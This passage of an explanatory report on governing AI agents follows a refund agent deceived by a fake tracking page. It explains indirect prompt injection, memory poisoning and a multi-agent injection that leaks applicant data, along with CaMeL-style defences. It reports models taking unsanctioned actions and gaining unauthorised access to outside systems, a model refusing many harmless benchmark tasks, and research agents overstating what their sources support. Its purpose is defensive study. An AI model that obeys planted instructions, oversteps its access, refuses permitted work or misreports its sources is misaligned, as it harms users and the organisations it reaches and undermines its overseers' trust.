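These schemes identify the agent, but a disputed purchase also raises the question of what the customer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, addresses this with signed statements called mandates:

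- A cart mandate covers a purchase that the customer approves in person. The merchant signs the items and price, and the customer signs her approval.
- An intent mandate covers a purchase made while the customer is away. She signs her instructions beforehand, including limits such as a maximum price.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

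Suppose the customer with the missing parcel sends her own shopping agent to buy a replacement for at most €480. If the agent paid €600, the signed limit would show that it had exceeded her instructions. But as with the manager's refund limit, the agent could buy two replacements at €480 each without violating the mandate, unless the mandate also capped the total.

Agents must identify themselves to use the schemes' tokens and mandates, but not yet to pay by card. An unlabelled agent in a customer's browser can still type her ordinary card number into the checkout page, and the payment would look to the network like a normal online purchase. Merchants can't refuse agents that don't use a scheme unless they can recognise them, which is the original problem. The networks could probably encourage identification most effectively by giving merchants better protection against disputes when an agent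 has identified itself.

### The arguments over a general duty

Fraud is one reason to want agents to identify themselves. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal a user's data. A label would let a shop ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, though it would not prevent the hijacking, since a hijacked agent would carry its normal label. A label would also help assign liability when a customer disputes a purchase, because records that show only an ordinary visit don't reveal whether the customer or her agent chose the item.

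Unlabelled agents can also cause problems for others. Amazon said in a complaint quoted by RetailWire that its advertisers pay only for views by people, so it had to build new ways to exclude automated traffic. Heavy traffic can slow a site too, although the site can limit requests without knowing who sends them. Signatures help prevent one agent from posing as another, but not from posing as a person.

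The privacy objection depends on how much an agent has to reveal. A label that names only a popular product reveals little about the agent's user. A label for a product with 50 users could make each of them fairly easy to follow, and an identifier tied to one user would let a site track what that person reads. People can read most public pages without giving their names. They would lose some of that freedom if they had to identify themselves whenever they used an agent to read, for instance to look up an illness.

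A label also makes discrimination easier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity together with Mozilla and others. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) warned that if websites could veto the software people use, they could forbid password managers, screen readers and price comparison tools. The brief cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. That figure concerns access, not labels, but a site must recognise a tool before it can exclude it. Amazon has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to exclude Comet, because it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices across other stores.

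Researchers who investigate websites especially need to avoid labelling their programs. EFF cites journalists who used a program to simulate an Amazon customer and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests. If such programs had to identify themselves, a company could show them different results from those its customers see. A general duty to identify agents would therefore need an exception for this kind of audit.

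Part of the dispute arises because Amazon's terms combine a duty to disclose with a duty to leave on request. The two can be separated. For example, Amazon labels its own program for fetching web pages at a user's request and publishes the program's addresses, but warns that it may not follow every instruction in a site's robots.txt file. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy argues that courts should distinguish malicious automation from disclosed software that a user directs. This distinction gives developers a reason to identify their agents, but only if disclosure brings some protection against arbitrary blocking. Without that protection, competitors could use the disclosure to block an honest developer's agent.

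### Identifying an agent without naming its user

One compromise is a pseudonymous credential, which lets a site recognise a returning agent without learning its user's name. If the agent misbehaves, the site can block the pseudonym. Using a different pseudonym for each site would prevent sites from comparing their records. This works well for limiting requests, but blocking a pseudonym does not recover stolen money. For payments, a trusted party would have to be able to identify the person behind the pseudonym when a court orders it, and that party could leak or misuse the information. Banks already hold their customers' names, so using a bank would add less risk than creating a new register.

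A second compromise is to require disclosure only for consequential actions, such as making a purchase or changing an account. Agents could read public pages unlabelled, within the same request limits as everyone else. This answers much of the privacy objection, since buyers usually give their names anyway. It would not help a site that wants to exclude agents from its advertising figures, and agents could still copy a whole site through many individually harmless requests. Sites would have to deal with those problems through request limits and contracts. An agent could also conceal itself at checkout, so developers or payment networks would still have to enforce the rule.

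Personhood credentials turn the problem around by letting people prove that they are people. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, set two basic requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and people must be able to use it without anyone linking their activity across services. In a common design, the credential contains a secret number, and the user's device computes

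pseudonym = hash(secret, site name).

Each person keeps the same pseudonym on a given site but has a different one on every other site. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing which credential.

A site that accepts such a credential cannot tell whether a human is present at that moment, because the holder could have passed it to an agent, rented it out or lost it to a thief. Adler and colleagues recognise these risks, and they also see a use in letting people vouch for their agents. The main benefit is a limit on how many pseudonyms each person can have on a site. If the site accepts one issuer, a person with 1,000 agents still has only one pseudonym there and cannot simply get another after a ban. If it accepts five issuers, the same person could have up to five pseudonyms.

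To show that a person was present, the device would have to run a new check, such as a face scan, each time. This is intrusive, and someone could still pass the check and then let an agent take over. Issuers would also gain power over who can use the web, and people without the required documents or devices could be shut out. Having several competing issuers would reduce that power but weaken the limit of one credential per person.

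The second compromise seems the most practical for the parcel carrier. Unlabelled agents could still look up parcels, and only changes to a delivery address would require a signed delegation. The carrier could add a personhood credential if people began creating thousands of accounts, but it would not need one to show a customer where her parcel is.

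## Checking the sources an agent relies on

An agent asking about a parcel needs to check that it is dealing with the real carrier, just as the carrier can check which agent is asking. In the refund case, the service agent opened an imitation of the carrier's tracking page, and the reruns suggested that the agents would probably not have paid without the fake page.

### Four questions about a source

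A source is anything from which an agent takes information, such as a web page, a database, an email or a tool's output. Checking one involves four separate questions:

- Did the content come from the publisher it names?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Is it true?
- Does it contain instructions that the agent should not obey?

A source can pass some of these checks and fail others. The carrier's real page may show the wrong status because a driver scanned the wrong parcel. An accurate page may contain a hidden line that instructs AI agents to do something unrelated. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because it reaches the model through content the model was only supposed to read.

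The imitation page had a valid certificate because certificate authorities will generally issue one to anyone who controls a domain, and whoever built the page had registered a domain that looked like the carrier's. The encrypted connection showed only that the agent had reached the look-alike domain and that nobody had changed the page on the way, not that the carrier ran the site.

| Method | Right publisher? | Unaltered? | True? | Unwanted instructions? |
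|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Confirms the domain only | Yes, in transit | No | No |
| Approved-source list | Yes, together with a certificate | Yes, in transit | Only if the listed source is reliable | No |
| Signed data feed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Provenance record | Confirms who signed it | Yes, since signing | No | No |
| Citation check | No | No | Only whether the source supports the claim | No |
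| Second independent source | Sometimes | Sometimes | Gives evidence | No |
| Tracking untrusted data | No | No | No | Limits what they can do |

### Approved lists and signed data feeds

An approved-source list names the sites or databases from which an agent may take a certain kind of information. The harness can block every other address for that purpose. Better still, it can build the address itself. The shop could store the carrier's address in its settings and have the harness add the tracking number from the order, so the model never chooses where to look. The certificate is then useful because it confirms that the agent reached the address the shop chose.

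Approving a site does not mean approving everything on it. Many sites publish text from strangers, such as reviews and job advertisements, and a company's own database may contain messages from customers.

With a signed data feed, the publisher signs each message and the harness checks the signature using a public key it obtained beforehand. The signature can still be checked after the message passes through an intermediary, such as a company that collects tracking data from many carriers, and an auditor can check it a year later. A web certificate protects only the connection, so a saved copy of a tracking page does not prove where the page came from.

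The carrier's signature should cover the parcel number and the time as well as the status. Otherwise, someone could present a genuine message that another parcel was lost as evidence for this order.

### Provenance records for media and tools

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to an image, video or other file. The record can include which camera or program produced the file and any later edits. It also contains a hash of the content, which no longer matches if the content is changed afterward. If the customer sent a photo of an empty doorstep, a C2PA record might show that a particular model of phone had taken it that morning, but not that it was her doorstep. A missing record means little, because taking a screenshot or uploading a file to a website often removes the record.

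Some laws require a simpler kind of marking, a label on AI-generated content. Otsuka and colleagues list Chinese labelling rules that date from September 2025. Such a label does not show whether the content is accurate, and people also produce plenty of false content.

Two comparable systems cover software, including the tools that agents call. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for signed statements about which build system produced a package and from what source code. Sigstore, a signing service, issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account, such as a developer's email address, and records the signature in a public log where the account's owner can check for signatures they did not make.

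An operator can use these records to confirm that a tool came from the expected developer, but a dishonest developer can sign a harmful tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in their tools' descriptions. The harness puts these descriptions into the model's prompt, so someone has to read a tool's description before approving the tool. The harness can then store a hash of the approved description and refuse the tool if the description changes.

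### Checking that a citation supports the claim

An agent that writes a report usually links its claims to web pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions, then tested whether each link worked and whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

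Longer searches made the citations less reliable. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make at most two tool calls, but only 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a quick look at the citations would not have revealed the decline.

Two features of the test may have lowered the scores. A model judged the claims and had to count any it was uncertain about as unsupported. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without its own link, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites different figures from two other benchmarks. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% in one, and the best system scored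 65% for citation quality in the other. No single error rate applies to all agents, so an operator should test its own agents.

A source may also support part of a claim while the agent overstates the rest. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Their method searches all the documents a report cites, once for evidence supporting a claim and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

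Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. On every set, at least 22% of each system's claims scored 3 or more, a level they consider materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They think reading so little contributes to smoothing, but Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so this can't explain most of the difference between systems.

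Ordinary users face similar problems. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing.

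Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The AI company Oumi and the New York Times tested the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi used its own model to judge support and adjusted the results for the accuracy of its AI judges, which people had checked by hand.

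Readers rarely catch these errors themselves. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

An auditor should check more than the links in the final text. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 people and found that some claims relied on search results that the chatbot never cited. If the record contains every result the agent received, the auditor can trace these claims too. When several agents worked on a report, a mistake in it may have arisen before the final text was written. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare sentences in the report with the planning agent's plan, the research agents' notes and a list of the links those agents verified.

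A citation check would not have prevented the refund. If the service agent had reported that the parcel was lost and linked to the tracking page, the page would have supported the claim.

### Asking a second, independent source

Before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, an agent can check a second source. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 5% of parcels. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same parcel only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. They disagree about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of parcels, which a person has to look into. If both sources copy their data from the same database, they always agree and are still wrong 5% of the time.

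The independence of sources therefore matters more than their number. Asking the same model several times does not produce independent answers. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that repeated answers often share hidden assumptions, so a majority vote can reinforce an error. Searching the web again may not help much either. Amani and colleagues found that each platform's search engine strongly favoured certain domains, and that the agents preferred to cite popular pages.

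Some publishers try to create false agreement by republishing the same claims under many names. Researchers worry that networks such as the pro-Russian Pravda sites do this partly to influence AI models. A program that simply counts sources would treat fifty copies of a claim as strong support.

Evidence on how well chatbots resist such claims is mixed. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after the charity had written about them. Neither test measured how much a network of sites had influenced the models, which would require comparing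 answers with and without those sites in the search results.

### Hidden instructions and planted content

Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of hidden instructions to AI models. Using two other search services as well, they confirmed about 15,300 cases on 11,700 pages. About eight pages per million in the main collection were affected. The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions with unusual wording.

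About 70% of the cases were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as code comments. Many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or detect automated visitors. About 1,500 were attempts to manipulate reputations, for instance by instructing the model to treat the page as the only reliable source on a subject.

The researchers then tested 13 models on such pages. Smaller models followed instructions in the page up to 8% of the time when they received it as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the input preserved the page's structure. Converting pages to plain text can therefore remove clues that help a model recognise an instruction as out of place.

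Agents are more vulnerable to determined attackers than to the average web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But even a low success rate is a risk when an attacker can try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once.

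Planted content can also reach an agent through its memory or through a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Chu warns that a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's stored memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. He cites an experiment in which attackers could only send the agent ordinary queries, yet 98.2% of their attempts to plant entries in its memory succeeded. That figure doesn't measure how often the entries later changed an action. An operator can limit the damage by recording where each memory came from, so that text from a web page still counts as untrusted when the agent recalls it.

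### CaMeL: keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Training a model to ignore hidden instructions reduces the risk but does not guarantee anything. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead restricts what untrusted data can do, whatever the model makes of it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design and extend it to several agents. It has three parts:

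1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out every step, and never reads the content that the tools return.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content, for instance to summarise an email. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and can apply security policies before each tool call.

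For a missing parcel, a simplified program might look like this:

```
status = read_tracking(order)
if status == "lost":
    refund(order)
else:
    email_customer(order, status)
```

A hidden instruction on the tracking page to pay someone else would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the planning model never receives the page. But a false status of "lost" would still trigger the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering", where untrusted data can determine which of the planned steps run but cannot add new ones.

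The shop could add a policy that blocks a refund unless the status came from the carrier. The policy would have to cover the "if" condition as well as the refund's details, because the order number and amount come from the shop's own database and checking them alone would reveal nothing suspicious. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some influence that passes through conditions, so the shop would need to test such a policy carefully.

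#### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

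Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each handover into a trusted message and a separate set of data. The interpreter prevents the message from depending on anything a tool returned, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. In the refund case, the service agent could ask the payment agent to refund an order but could not include text from the tracking page in that request.

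#### Security and completed tasks

Tests of multi-CaMeL used MultiAgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacked versions for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The cost was a drop in the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed:

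| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With separate CaMeL agents | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because it refused many of the others even when they contained no attack. Including those refusals lowers its rate from 69.1% to 52.6%.

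Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program provides for it. Stronger models plan better and generally lost fewer tasks. On a second benchmark, covering industrial maintenance, multi-CaMeL reduced Fable 5's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.9% and GPT-5.5's from 87.5% to 79.5%. Across both benchmarks, the two strongest models lost about 7 to 21 percentage points.

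GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL lowered its score by about 21 points with no measured gain in security. The design could still be useful for strong models, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and people who adapt their attacks have had some success against every leading model they tried. But the case for using CaMeL with such models rests more on its design than on these results. For payments, the loss seems acceptable if a person handles the tasks that fail. A research assistant that cannot spend money or send anything probably doesn't need CaMeL.

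#### Other ways to track data

Other designs label each piece of data and keep the label with the data throughout the run. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES, which relies mainly on such labels, with NeuroTaint, which also looks for signs that untrusted text influenced the model's reasoning. Labels alone can be too broad. If an agent reads one web page early in a run, everything it writes afterwards may count as untrusted. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many tracking methods slow agents down, and that these defences often ask a person to approve an action that breaks a policy. A manager who receives dozens of these requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

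### What would have stopped the refund

The shop has three practical ways to check a parcel's status. The harness could use a fixed address for the carrier, the carrier could sign its status messages, or the shop could check again before paying, for example by asking the carrier's claims desk to look at the driver's delivery photo.

| Problem | Fixed carrier address | Signed status message | Second check |
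|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation tracking page | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the shop finds the claims desk's contact details itself |
| An intermediary changes the status | Only if the agent contacts the carrier directly | Stops it | Probably reveals it |
| The carrier's own data is wrong | No | No | Reveals it if the photo contradicts the data |
| Hidden instruction on the carrier's real page | No | Only if the agent receives nothing except the signed status | No |
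| Three payments that together exceed the limit | No | No | No |

A fixed address would have been enough to guard against this imitation page, and it is the easiest of the three to set up because the shop needs nothing new from the carrier. A signed message would provide better evidence for a later audit, but the carrier would have to offer one. The harness would also need the carrier's key in advance, since an imitation page could supply its own.

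The second check takes the most time, so the shop might reserve it for refunds above a certain amount. It is also the only one of the three that could reveal an honest mistake by the carrier. None of the checks replaces the cumulative refund limit.

### Who could require source checks

The AI Act makes deployers of high-risk agents responsible only for input data they control, so pressure to check outside sources will probably have to come from contracts. An insurer that covers lost parcels could refuse to reimburse the shop without a signed status from the carrier. A company that buys research from an agent could require a citation check on every claim it plans to publish. Regulators could set similar conditions for uses such as medical advice or lending.

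Whoever sets the requirement also has to decide what counts as proof. A record that the agent verified the source is weak evidence, because the harness could have written it even if no check took place. A signed message is much stronger evidence, since an auditor can verify the signature again. The other party's records can also confirm that the agent asked and what answer it received. An auditor could also give the agent an imitation page in a simulation and see whether it still pays.

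Requirements like these could do harm if they limited agents to approved sources. A small carrier or local newspaper may be accurate but unable to afford signed feeds or a lengthy application. Agents already prefer popular pages, and a list drawn up by a few large companies could make that preference permanent. An operator can reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, accepting applications and reviewing refusals. It can also let agents read unlisted sources freely and require an approved source only before a consequential action.

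Approved lists also spread mistakes. A fake page has to work on each shop separately, but an error in a feed that thousands of shops trust could trigger thousands of wrong refunds within minutes. Every signature would be valid, and a second source that drew on the same feed would repeat the error. Shops that rely on a shared feed need a way to notice an unusual number of parcels reported lost and pause refunds until someone has checked with the carrier.

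## Reporting an agent's decision logic and risks

The shop can fix its refund limit and its carrier address, but outsiders will know only if it tells them. Most people who deal with an agent never see its records and have to rely on what the operator publishes. A public report should help them with the decisions they face:

- A company that may deploy the agent needs to know how often it fails at similar tasks and how much a failure can cost.
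- A business that may deal with the agent, such as the parcel carrier, needs to know who runs it, what it may do and whom to contact if something goes wrong.
- A regulator needs to know how many people the agent affects, what has already gone wrong and whether the operator would notice a repeat.
- A customer who may contest a decision needs to know what information the agent considers and who can overturn the result.

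### What to include

Statutory documentation duties cover few agents, so most operators have to decide for themselves what to report. The report should start with the agent's purpose, the tasks the agent should not do, and the exact system the report covers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report for banks' agents that covers a single deployment, meaning a particular model version with its harness settings, tools, credentials and accountable owner at a stated time. The paper notes that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials, so a product name alone is not enough to identify the system.

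For each permission, readers need to know whether software enforces the limit or only the agent's instructions mention it. They also need to know which actions require a person's approval and how often that person refuses. If a manager approved all 400 requests, each within seconds, the approval step probably offers little protection.

An operator can state exactly only the part of an agent's decision logic that consists of software rules, such as a refund limit. The rest is the model's judgement, for which there is no formula. The operator can still list the information the model receives, the sources of that information, the choices open to the model, and the people or rules that can override the model. It can also publish the results of counterfactual tests, such as the shop's reruns with and without the imitation tracking page, which are more useful than the model's own account of its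 reasons.

Test results should include the number of attempts, the number of failures and the conditions. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The failure rate is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The figure is also a poor guide to how often a released product would misbehave, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases were off.

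Operators should also explain how they searched for incidents, because readers need to know what was searched to judge what a count of incidents means. In July 2026 Anthropic accurately disclosed the three cases it then knew of in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

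The remaining, shorter items cover what the operator records and for how long, how to verify the agent's identity, how to reach a person with authority over it, and what has changed since the last version.

### How existing formats compare

Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short form with six questions. The first five match their conditions for an audit, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. They partly completed a card for Aegis, the program that checks tool calls. The card lists the program's strengths, but also states that Aegis captures only part of a delegation chain and has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

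If the shop had filled out a card honestly before the refunds, its answer to the question about rules would have shown that nobody could check the limit per order, because the record had no order numbers. But the card covers only the evidence an agent leaves, so an agent that often makes mistakes could still have an excellent card, and a customer couldn't learn from it how the agent decides.

The Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is much closer to a full report. It makes a claim that a test can refute, namely that a deployment *D* works reliably within the scope

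*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*T* is the agent's degree of autonomy, from T0, where it can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. *O* is the setting where it works, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and *C* is the set of controls. The refund agent would probably be at T3, because it handles complaints alone but must ask a manager about larger refunds. Its permitted actions would include refunds, and its prohibited ones might include changing a customer's bank details. If a tester found that its credentials allowed such a change, the claim would be false.

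The profile also contains the evidence, minimum standards, an expiry date and a list of changes that would void the profile. An agent that fails a minimum safety standard cannot have a profile, however good its average performance. At the first of three levels of assurance, the operator assembles its own evidence. At the second, it tests the deployment in its actual environment, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. Readers can therefore see from the level whether anyone other than the operator has checked the claim.

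These profiles are still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues circulated them as a working draft in September 2026. They don't cover fairness or explainability, so a customer who wanted to contest a refusal would need more than these profiles.

Developers of large models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the risk of severe harm is acceptable. These documents are often detailed, but a company that adds its own harness, tools and permissions to a model cannot assume that the results apply to its agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of 30 leading agents.

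That count comes from the AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose. The latest edition covers 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 items of information on each. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* gives these results:

- Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, four had any published safety evaluation of the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
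- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23 of the 30, there was no information about testing by third parties.

The researchers used only public information and ran no tests, so the counts measure disclosure, not safety. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Only 23% of the companies responded when the researchers invited corrections. The counts are also almost a year old, and some developers may have published more since. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about the underlying models declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

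### A test case: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published more about severe risks than most developers, and outsiders have reviewed its reports since the first. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its estimate to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

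The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has three main parts. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It also expects safeguards such as monitoring to prevent most of the catastrophes that misalignment could cause, although it rates them only "somewhat likely" to work against misalignment that is both pervasive and unnoticed.

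In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. Their conclusion could therefore stop being true when Anthropic builds a more capable model, even if nothing else changes.

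They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. This is consistent with their best guess, because a reviewer can guess that a risk is low if that seems more likely than not, but can only rule it out with tests that would have given a different result if the risk had been high.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore got a more favorable impression of the monitoring, which they could not have corrected by reading more carefully.

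METR described its review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers had no evidence beyond the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic also left at least some embarrassing information in its own report. According to The Next Web, the report disclosed that filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months.

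### When withholding is justified

An operator can have good reasons to withhold details. A description of exactly what a monitor misses would help an attacker, and sometimes the agent being monitored. Similarly, if the shop announced that it checks with the carrier's claims desk only for refunds above €100, dishonest customers would claim €99 to avoid the check. Publishing an agent's full instructions could let competitors copy months of work, and real transcripts may contain customers' addresses and complaints.

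But an operator can use the same reasons to hide bad results, so readers need a statement of what kind of information is missing, why, and whether it would affect the conclusions. METR includes such statements in its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

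The November statement was much less reassuring. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help competitors make faster progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can at least tell from these disclosures that the remaining evidence is not enough to check the conclusions.

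The usual remedy is to let an outside reviewer see material withheld from the public. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in March, it read five passages left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In the autumn, with deeper access, METR disagreed on a more specific point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but adds that the models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

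Anthropic had already widened METR's access by the time that review came out on 5 November. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and that it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Removing the veto is an improvement, because even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and the public may never hear of a review that a company has blocked.

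SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that it has no authority the company cannot revoke. The point about authority seems right, since Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR has published unwelcome findings under worse terms than these, and its request for transcripts led to the discovery of the fourth incident. Such access is a good way to find out what a public report omits, but a regulator would still need the power to compel changes.

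A shop doesn't need resident evaluators. It could give the full report to its payment company and an auditor, and publish a shorter version with a note of what it left out.

### A specimen report for the refund agent

The specimen below is invented. It assumes that the shop has since introduced a cumulative refund limit and a fixed address for the carrier.

| Item | Vague statement | Measurable statement |
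|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | "Our AI helps with your orders." | The agents handle complaints about missing parcels. They do not handle damaged goods or decide on credit. |
| Model, instructions and tools | "We use advanced AI." | Two agents can read orders, look up parcels, pay refunds and send emails. The auditor's version names the model version and includes the instructions. |
| Permissions and approval | "Strict controls apply to refunds." | The payment system blocks any refund that would bring the total for an order above €200, unless a manager approves it. The agents cannot change this limit. |
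| Decisions and overrides | "The AI considers many factors." | The agents refund an order if the customer reports a parcel missing and the carrier lists it as lost. The model judges what the customer's message means. A manager can reverse any refusal. |
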